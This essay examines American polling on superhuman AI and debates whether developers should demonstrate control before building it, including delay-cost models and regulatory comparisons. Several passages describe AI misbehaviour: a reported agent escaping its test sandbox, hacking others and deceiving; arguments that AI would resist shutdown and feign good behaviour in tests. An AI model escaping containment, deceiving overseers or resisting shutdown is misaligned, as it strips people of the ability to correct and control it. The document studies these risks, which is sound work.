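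Oddly, 23% called extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them may think extinction is too unlikely to matter. Others may have misread the scale, which ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad". Someone in a hurry could choose "very bad" to mean that extinction would be very bad. If some people did, the true share who consider it a good reason is higher than the reported 66%.

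At least a third of the sample accepted both uncontrollable AI as a reason to hold back and scientific progress as a reason to go ahead. Holding both views would explain why someone wants superhuman AI built only after proof that it can be controlled, since people who see nothing to gain from it have no reason to want it even then.

But a pollster's list can't show what people worried about before they read it. A respondent who had never connected AI with extinction could see it on the list and sensibly agree that it would be a good reason to stop.

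### Reasons in people's own words

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew asked the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, then sorted their answers by theme.

Pew Research Center asked only people who rated the risks of AI as high to explain their concerns. The most common theme was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. According to New Space Economy (2025), a news site that summarised the results, 27% gave answers of this kind, 11% mentioned malicious uses such as scams and hacking, and 9% mentioned jobs. Eighteen percent mentioned harm to accurate information, and Pew reports that 17% were concerned about people's ability to control AI. That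 17% is about one in ten of all adults.

Even this figure includes people worried about a different problem. One man Pew quotes on control wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He feared that laws would fall behind the technology, which could happen even if every AI system had a working off switch. Others pictured rebellious machines. Eileen Yam, who co-wrote the Pew report, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that a notable share of the written answers mentioned the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

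Control came up less often in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the firm recorded 1,087 adults saying how they felt about AI and sorted the transcripts. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes. Only a few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to be in control of it.

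Worries about jobs ranked near the top in the Slingshot Strategies study but below worries about control in Pew's, probably in large part because the questions differed. Pew asked about risks to society, while Slingshot Strategies asked how people felt, which invites them to think about their own lives. Pew and Slingshot Strategies may also have sorted similar answers differently. A complaint that nobody is regulating AI could count as a worry about control in Pew's study and as a worry about regulation in the Slingshot Strategies study.

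Privacy isn't among the five themes New Space Economy lists. In the Slingshot Strategies study, it came up mainly when the firm asked about particular AI companies. People who had opinions about them often talked about data and surveillance.

People can express any of these worries when a survey prompts them. When Slingshot Strategies told people that an AI executive had warned of losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition. AP-NORC's September poll listed both human control and protecting workers as goals, which may be why the two ranked about equally. One Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Someone like him could readily agree that companies should prove control first, even though he worries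 more about jobs.

People also want more control over whether AI is used in their own lives. In the Pew survey, 57% said they had little or no such control, and 61% wanted more. A person whose bank has replaced its staff with a chatbot may welcome any statement that humans should be in charge. That frustration could explain some of the agreement with the control-first condition, although no poll has tested the link.

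### AI acting alone and people misusing it

By September 2026, 73% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Most of the rest had no opinion.

Being able to control AI would address only part of the larger worry. A company might prove that it can correct and shut down its system, then use the system to crush its competitors or sell it to a dictator. Reliable control could even make the system more useful to the company or the dictator, because it would do what they wanted. The 65% who accepted concentration of power as a reason not to build superhuman AI therefore have a concern that requiring control first doesn't address.

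People had to choose their greater worry, so more Americans than the 33% who chose AI acting on its own may fear it. In CBS News' poll earlier that month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this wasn't the most common worry.

Fear for human survival appears to have grown since 2023. Rethink Priorities (2023) cites a YouGov poll from that spring in which 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a different sample and a slightly different question, asked after a month of public warnings about rogue AI agents, but those differences probably don't explain the entire 27-point gap.

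Rethink Priorities' own survey in April 2023 found much less alarm. Only 4% of Americans named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% named nuclear war. The question allowed one answer, so the result doesn't count people who ranked AI second. But concern was also low on other questions. 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, 22% within 50 years, and 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Pollsters would need to repeat the questions to find out how many people hold these views today.

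The survey also found that everyday worry about AI at the time was most closely linked to expecting it to do more harm than good. Worry was less closely linked to expecting extinction, and least closely of the three to expecting AI to surpass human intelligence.

### Distrust of the companies

Most Americans think the AI industry has selfish motives. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies and developers were trying to use AI for. Seventy-eight percent said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. But 71% said companies were trying to advance science and medicine, and 68% said they were trying to make people's tasks easier. At least 49% therefore believed that companies wanted both power and scientific progress.

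In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Many may have formed this opinion recently. In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, and 54% said they didn't know enough to say, while 37% said no and 5% said yes.

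People are less sure who should be in charge instead. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. National regulators and independent scientific organisations also ranked above technology companies, which came fourth. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement on who should regulate it. CBS News found in May that 67% doubted government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

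Some people may find it hard to accept anyone's proof that AI can be controlled. In Bryson Gillette's survey, one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, as did 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact.

All this suggests that the control-first majority may be motivated less by fear of superhuman AI than by dislike of Meta or OpenAI owning it. If so, they might accept the same machine from a university or a public laboratory. Responses to the June 2026 statement don't show which concern people had, because the statement was about what AI companies should do.

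Bullock and colleagues ran the best available test, using the 2023 survey described earlier. They measured perceived danger by averaging agreement with four statements about AI causing extinction and harming the respondent, people in the US, and future generations. To measure trust in companies, they asked whether people trusted AI companies, and whether they believed that developers put safety before profit and that an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions. They then estimated how each attitude related to support for slowing AI down and for banning advanced AI, first leaving perceived danger out of the analysis and then including it.

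Each number below is the change in support, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), when an attitude rises by one standard deviation and the other measured traits stay the same.

| Attitude | Slowing AI, danger left out | Slowing AI, danger included | Bans, danger left out | Bans, danger included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
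| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived danger | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

Perceived danger has by far the strongest link with support for bans. People who score 1.6 points higher on perceived danger than otherwise similar people score about one point higher on support for bans, with both measured on seven-point scales.

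People who distrust AI companies are slightly more likely to want a ban, but this difference disappears among people who think AI is equally dangerous. This counts against the idea that people want bans mainly because they dislike the companies. Even after accounting for perceived danger, though, those who distrust the companies are somewhat more likely to support slowing AI down.

Distrust may still matter indirectly. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly because it affects how dangerous people think AI is. Someone who believes developers put profit before safety has good reason to expect accidents. But people who think AI is dangerous could also come to distrust whoever builds it. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show which attitude came first. It also dates from 2023, and distrust could have a stronger effect now that more people know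 who runs the companies.

People who trust the government more, by contrast, are more likely to support bans, presumably because they expect the government to enforce them. Widespread doubt about government could therefore be keeping support for a legal ban lower than it would be if it depended only on fear of AI.

The measure of danger covers much more than extinction. On average, respondents were close to neutral on whether AI was likely to cause human extinction (3.9 on a scale where 4 is neutral), but leaned towards agreeing that it might harm future generations (5.1).

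### What people expect to happen

Many people who oppose superhuman AI think companies will build it anyway. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 67% expected someone to develop it, 23% expected something to prevent it, such as government action or technical limits, and 11% weren't sure. Since 64% opposed building it under current conditions, at least 31% of adults opposed it but expected it to happen. The most common expectation was that developers would build it with minimal safeguards.

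The groups most opposed to superhuman AI are also the most likely to expect it. Among people who scored high on the survey's test about AI's abilities, 77% thought someone would develop superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. Only 14% of people aged 55 and over thought something would prevent it, half the share among younger adults.

This pessimism could make the demand for control more urgent, since proof that superhuman AI can be controlled matters more if companies are going to build it with few safeguards. But people who think nothing will stop the companies may agree that proof should come first and still do nothing to bring that about.

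Americans worry mostly about future AI, because they don't yet rate existing systems very highly. Gallup (2026) found that they still thought AI did worse than people at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, including driving and giving medical advice. Fewer people said so than in 2023, though most who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person.

### Which arguments change minds

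*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to arguments about AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part.

In the first round, listeners heard the argument that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. A warning from someone who sells the product can sound like advertising or hypocrisy. In the Slingshot Strategies study, several people pointed out without prompting that Musk was building what he warned about, and a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk.

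For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed-off test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most listeners hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect and made future catastrophes seem plausible to people who had dismissed them as scaremongering.

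The incident may well have changed their minds, but the test can't prove it, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction. No comparison group heard the second script without the incident, so the incident's effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

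Focus groups are also a poor way to measure public opinion. They are too small to represent the country, and participants influence one another. Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, so it recorded what persuaded people during the sessions. It didn't test whether they still believed the message a month later, after hearing a good counterargument.

Engagious also tried an optimistic script. Listeners doubted its promises of much better health, longer lives and more food, and they didn't believe that AI would solve its own energy problem. This suggests that a reply to their worries might have had trouble persuading them. In Bryson Gillette's survey, by contrast, most people accepted similar benefits as good reasons to build superhuman AI. The two results are compatible, because someone can agree that ending disease would be a good reason to build superhuman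 AI while doubting that it would end disease.

Listeners in the first round supported all six safety policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in its recommended message include government testing, reporting of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some of the men feared that China would ignore any limits the US placed on itself. None of these policies would stop a company from building superhuman AI, so the groups don't show whether people who aren't worried about catastrophe would also support the control-first condition.

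## Is it right to require control before building?

Majorities can be wrong, so the polls don't settle whether companies should have to show control first. The case for the condition is an argument in five steps:

1. An AI system more capable than people could act against them in ways they could not correct.
2. Nobody can yet show in advance that such a system would not do this.
3. The loss of control could be permanent.
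4. If people wait, they can still build the system later.
5. People should therefore wait until somebody can show that they would keep control.

The fifth step doesn't quite follow from the first four. Waiting has drawbacks, and it reduces the danger only if people use the time to make the system safer. Someone can accept the first four steps and still want to build now because they think a delay would do more harm than good.

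### Why people might lose control

The most detailed defence of the first three steps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* argues that a system with almost any goal has reason to resist being switched off. The essay's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. Stockfish does this without hating its opponents, and a superhuman system wouldn't need to hate people to resist them.

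Developers train AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, so they can't write a safe goal directly into a system smarter than humans. They also can't yet predict from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. According to MIRI, testing helps less than it seems to, because a system too weak to defeat its makers has good reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

The third step, permanence, is the subject of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about projects where people get only one try. In 1982 NASA engineers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The radio link was their way to fix mistakes from Earth, and this mistake broke it. Control over an AI system is also a way to fix mistakes, so a failure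 of control could be impossible to fix.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. Most AI researchers are far less pessimistic. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

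Reviewers also found gaps in the book. Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no concern for people could probably kill everyone, but calls for a fuller defence of the book's later assumptions.

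These gaps weaken the claim in the book's title more than the control-first argument, which rests only on the possibility that people could lose control. A 5% chance of losing everything may be reason enough to wait.

### How the defenders differ

Yudkowsky and Soares want the longest and broadest halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how MIRI's researchers would arrange it. A coalition led by the US and China would limit the size of AI training runs and forbid some research, potentially for decades. The halt would begin before anyone built AI able to take over AI research, because such a system might produce a superhuman one within months or a few years.

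The Future of Life Institute's statement would prohibit only superintelligence, until scientists and the public are satisfied. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would instead have governments prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while they build institutions that could manage it.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, asks, "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" He and other scientists warned in *Managing AI Risks* (2023) that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. But he reads the institute's statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, which would let a developer start building as soon as it had them.

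An objection to one version may not apply to another. For example, someone who fears losing decades of medical progress has more reason to oppose MIRI's halt than Russell's safety requirement.

### Consent to the risk

People who would bear a risk this large also seem entitled to a say in whether anyone takes it, even if the odds are good. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse, but the driver does ask, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

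It is hard to say whose consent AI developers need. A surgeon needs the patient's consent. If everyone on Earth could veto a technology, a single objector could stop it, but if nobody has a veto, some people will bear a risk they never accepted. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. Nobody has measured opinion on superhuman AI in most countries, but in the US and Britain a majority opposes building it under present conditions.

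Waiting also imposes a risk on people who may not have agreed to it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, which here stands for the ordinary ageing and illness that superintelligence might cure. Someone with a year to live could lose their only chance of a cure because healthy voters preferred to wait.

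Bostrom's reasoning implies that old and ill people should want superintelligence soonest. But older Americans are more likely than younger ones to oppose building it. They may doubt that it would save them, or they may be thinking of their grandchildren, a possibility Bostrom mentions. Whatever their reasons, their stated views are better evidence of what they would consent to than a calculation made on their behalf.

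Voters who know little about AI should still get to decide, just as patients who know little about surgery still decide whether to have an operation. A common objection is that voters know too little. Few could explain how developers train a model, and many don't know that AI can deceive people. But a surgeon has to explain an operation and ask the patient before performing it, and developers have the same duty to the public.

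Experts are better placed to estimate the risk, but they have no special authority on whether it is worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for AI's benefits, and puts his own at 2%. Nothing in computer science shows that 2% is right and 0.01% is wrong. Häggström adds that even 2% would be reckless as a limit for each new model, because the risks add up. After 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

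The objection does show that a poll isn't consent. Someone who agrees or disagrees with a statement in a few seconds, without hearing the other side, has not made an informed choice about whether to wait or build. But better-informed people don't seem keener to build. The Americans who scored highest on Bryson Gillette's quiz about AI's abilities were also the most opposed.

### If somebody else builds it first

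A company that waits may let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of disaster and its rival a 20% risk. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the careful company doubles the risk by waiting.

Every company can consider itself the careful one. Scher and colleagues write that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. If his competitors think the same way, they will all run a risk that each would rather avoid.

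The same problem arises between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. So the objection applies much more strongly to one country waiting alone than to countries waiting together.

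Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks governments could agree to wait because none of them gains from a technology that nobody can control. He argues this in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. His reasoning works if governments believe that superhuman AI would escape everyone's control. A government that put the chance of this at 5%, and expected to dominate the world if all went well, might take the risk.

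Each side would therefore need to check on the other. This may be possible for now, because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors could trace. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that inspections could expose secrets. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where outsiders would see less of it. Strict worldwide enforcement would avoid that, but he fears it could lead towards a totalitarian system.

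### Learning control by building

Engineers usually learn to make a machine safe by building one and seeing what goes wrong. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study it directly, try to make it fail and use its help. He suggests moving quickly until developers have such a system, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. This is nearly the opposite of the control-first condition, which requires evidence before anyone builds the system.

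His models mostly place the whole risk of catastrophe at the moment of launch, so in them a system that has been built but not launched is safe to study. But an OpenAI agent has already escaped from a closed-off training environment. If a much more capable system could do the same, a pause between building and launch would begin too late.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* also gives an example of how experience can fall short. Before NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it had flown earlier probes, understood the physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber. It still lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth could reproduce.

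Researchers could still learn a lot from systems that are not superhuman. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition would let them study expert-level AI, so this objection has limited force against it. Under MIRI's halt, researchers would lose much of that learning, but there would be less chance of somebody building superhuman AI by accident.

### A condition that nobody can meet

If superhuman AI is uncontrollable by definition, as Stephen Fry thinks, requiring control before building amounts to a permanent ban. Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent by habit. The people who decide when to end it will probably be neither very old nor very ill, so they and their successors can always wait a little longer.

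How serious this problem is depends on the standard of proof, which the next section examines. No engineer can prove that a bridge will never fall, so a demand for certainty would have prevented bridges from being built too. A requirement that the risk be below a stated level is at least possible to meet. Legislators could also set a date to review the requirement, so that they would have to defend any further delay instead of letting it continue by default.

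The reason developers fail to meet the condition also matters. If regulators set an absurd standard, people would lose a great benefit for nothing. But if researchers tried for decades and still couldn't find a way to keep control, that would be a good reason not to build. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, though only after a very long delay, during which genetically engineered geniuses might help solve the problem.

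### Where the line falls, and whether anyone will reach it

"Smarter than humans" is not a clear threshold. AI can surpass people at chess, then at mathematics, and still be worse at running a shop, so there may be no single day when a system becomes superhuman.

A law can set a measurable limit even when danger increases gradually. Drivers don't suddenly become dangerous at the legal alcohol limit, but the limit is useful because police can test for it. Scher and colleagues propose measuring the computation used to train an AI system and forbidding training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can already download, took four or five times that much. The threshold is low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, but a limit this cautious would also stop a lot of ordinary AI.

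The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the feared kind of AI is coming. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories and workers had to adapt. They argue that cleverness doesn't make a system powerful, because its power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They say people can keep control in familiar ways, such as limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. They favor preparing society to withstand accidents and misuse, and they oppose restricting who may build AI, partly because such restrictions concentrate power in a few hands.

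Slow adoption would give society time to adapt to chatbots in hospitals and banks. It would offer less protection from a system that causes harm from inside its developer's computers, before any customer has adopted it. The OpenAI agent's escape was a small example of this, and also a reason not to assume that familiar controls will always hold.

Still, some forms of the control-first condition are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If their controls work, developers should be able to demonstrate them. If superhuman AI is impossible, a ban that covers only superhuman AI does little harm. The harm comes when legislators use a cautious substitute, such as a limit on computation, that also forbids useful systems.

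### What a delay costs

Superhuman AI might cure diseases, so delaying it could mean more people die. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. Whether the harm from delay outweighs the risk of building too early depends on numbers that nobody knows.

Suppose that building now carries a 10% chance of losing everything. If success is worth 100, building now is worth 90 on average. Waiting would cut the risk to 4%, but each year of delay would cost 1% of the value. After *t* years, building is worth

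96 × 0.99^*t*

This falls to 90.4 after six years and 89.5 after seven, when it is slightly below the value of building now. Waiting is therefore better than building now for up to about six years. If waiting cuts the risk only to 9%, the starting figure is 91, and the advantage is gone after about a year.

| Risk if built now | Risk after waiting | Yearly cost of delay | Longest wait that pays |
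|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 6.4 years |
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | None |
| 50% | 44% | 1% | 11.3 years |
| 10% | 4% | 2.5% | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 4% | 0.1% | 65 years |

These are the longest waits worth accepting, and the best waits are shorter. If all the improvement came in the first two years, it would be best to build after two years.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how much it reduces the risk compared with what is lost each year by waiting, and less on how large the risk is today. Someone who thinks the risk is 50%, but that researchers will learn nothing by waiting, would see no benefit in a delay. For that person, the choice is between building now and never building. Requiring proof of control has an advantage over a fixed delay because the risk must fall before anyone builds.

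The loss from each year of delay depends on whose lives count. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. A yearly loss of around 1% therefore makes sense if only living people matter and superhuman AI would prevent nearly every death at once. The loss would be lower if cures took years to reach patients, or if less advanced AI could find many of them anyway. If future generations count too, a year's delay loses a tiny part of what is at stake, and even a very long wait can be worthwhile for a small reduction in risk.

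Delay could also leave people exposed to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that safe superintelligence might protect people from engineered diseases and other threats from new technology. Delay then reduces the total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with those threats.

### What published models recommend

Economists and philosophers have made more careful versions of this calculation, with very different results. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, but when γ is 2 or more,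 well-being has a ceiling that no income can lift it past.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, wealth alone doesn't justify the 10% risk in the invented example. The risk becomes acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, because longer lives, unlike a bigger income, can make up for the risk of shorter ones.

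Jones compares using the AI with never using it, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk falls. His model therefore can't show that it is wrong to require control before building. If a 10% risk is acceptable in the model, building now is better than never building, but waiting until the risk falls to 4% could be better than either. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

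Bostrom accepts much larger risks. His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

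When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually less than ten years. In the version without discounting, people should build once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ is the death rate after success, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. At that point, another year of safety work would save no more expected life than people would lose to ordinary deaths. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at 0.07%. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should build once the risk falls to about 19%. They would wait about nine years if the risk started at 50%, and build immediately if it started at 10%.

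This result depends heavily on the 2.5% death rate. Bostrom chose it because it gives an average of 40 more years of life if everyone faces the same risk of dying every year. But most people are unlikely to die soon, and only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. With a death rate of 0.76%, the best time to build under the same formula is when the risk from AI falls to about 6%. Starting from a 10% risk, people would wait nearly five years instead of building at once. The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because death rates rise as people age.

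Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. An individual faces the same odds either way, but only extinction would end every family, language and country. Jones notes that many people see the two as different, which could lead to more caution.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations. Häggström objects that he himself cares about them. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom answers that the implications of considering only living people are worth studying as part of a wider view, though it isn't the position he would take overall.

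His model with safety tests is closer to the control-first condition. In it, developers launch when tests suggest the system is safe enough and keep working when they don't, which works better than fixing the launch date in advance. But the imagined tests mostly separate terrible systems from ones that are not obviously terrible, and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that much smaller risks, of a few per cent, could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should take larger risks, which is a reason not to leave the choice to a few people who run AI companies.

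Governments can also pay for safety work. In his 2025 paper, Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national income each year on reducing AI risk is justified in most cases, even ignoring the welfare of future generations. If the money helped researchers learn faster, a shorter delay would reduce risk by the same amount.

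### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Makers of other dangerous products already have to show that those products are safe. Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction would be inconsistent with how governments treat nuclear power and other hazards, which they regulate strictly to prevent far less likely and far smaller disasters. US rules for three technologies illustrate this burden of proof.

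| Technology | When the maker needs permission | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Before trials on people, and again before sale | Laboratory and animal studies, then trials on growing numbers of volunteers |
| Airliners | Before carrying passengers | Engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights |
| Nuclear plants | Before construction, and before operation | Engineering analysis, tests of parts and the record of earlier reactors |
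| Superhuman AI under the control-first condition | Before building | Not yet agreed |

The rules for nuclear plants are the closest match to requiring control before building, since a company must produce its safety case before construction starts. A drug company can make a new molecule in the laboratory before proving that it is a safe medicine, and a manufacturer can fly a prototype before regulators approve the design for passengers. Requiring proof of safety before release, which most Britons want for AI, is closer to the rules for medicines and aircraft.

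None of these regulators demands certainty. Aviation regulators aim to keep any failure that would destroy an airliner to about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for serious damage to a reactor's core is about once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate such small chances because they have long records of how valves, engines and pumps fail. No such records exist for superhuman AI systems, so a developer who claimed a one-in-a-million risk would have little to base it on.

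The other technologies also have a test stage that society can survive. A trial drug may kill a volunteer and a prototype may crash with its pilot, but regulators can then stop the project. With superhuman AI, the test itself might cause a disaster that society can't survive. A pill also can't behave differently because it is in a trial. Until 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test, but engineers had programmed them to do it. A capable AI system might behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

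The comparison also supports some of the objections to waiting. People blame regulators when a drug kills patients, but rarely when patients die while a good drug awaits approval. In the US, the cost of meeting safety rules was one reason companies almost stopped ordering nuclear plants after the 1970s. Coal supplied some of the electricity those plants would have produced, and its smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents.

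How well a legal burden of proof works also depends on who checks the proof. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the model.

The nearest precedent for a risk to everyone is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the test went ahead without the public knowing. Browne says the cases differ because the physicists' calculations pointed to safety, while leading AI scientists say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Häggström is less reassured by the precedent, noting that the physicists' written report ended by calling further work on the question "highly desirable".

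## What would count as showing that such a system can be controlled?

Polls on whether control should be demonstrated before AI smarter than humans is built don't define "demonstrate," and researchers haven't agreed on a definition either. The possible standards, from strictest to loosest, are a mathematical proof, a safety case that outsiders review, broad scientific consensus, passing specified tests, and a working off switch. Nobody can yet offer a proof, a convincing safety case or a consensus for a superhuman system. A developer could still lose control of a system that passed the tests or had an off switch.

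### From proof to off switch

A mathematical proof would show that a system can't break a stated rule, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable advanced AI. Australian researchers completed such a proof for ordinary software in 2009, showing that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. But seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which people wrote and can read, while an AI model consists of billions of numbers produced by training.

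A proof also covers only what its specification includes, and researchers specify control in different ways. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), lists four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A system should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, not deceive them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as it changes. *Human Control* (2023) instead counts a shutdown problem as solved if the expected value to the human isn't negative. A system with a small chance of causing disaster could meet that standard if its likely benefits were large enough. The definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) allows a system to resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later. A developer could prove that a system has one of these properties even if it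 lacks the others.

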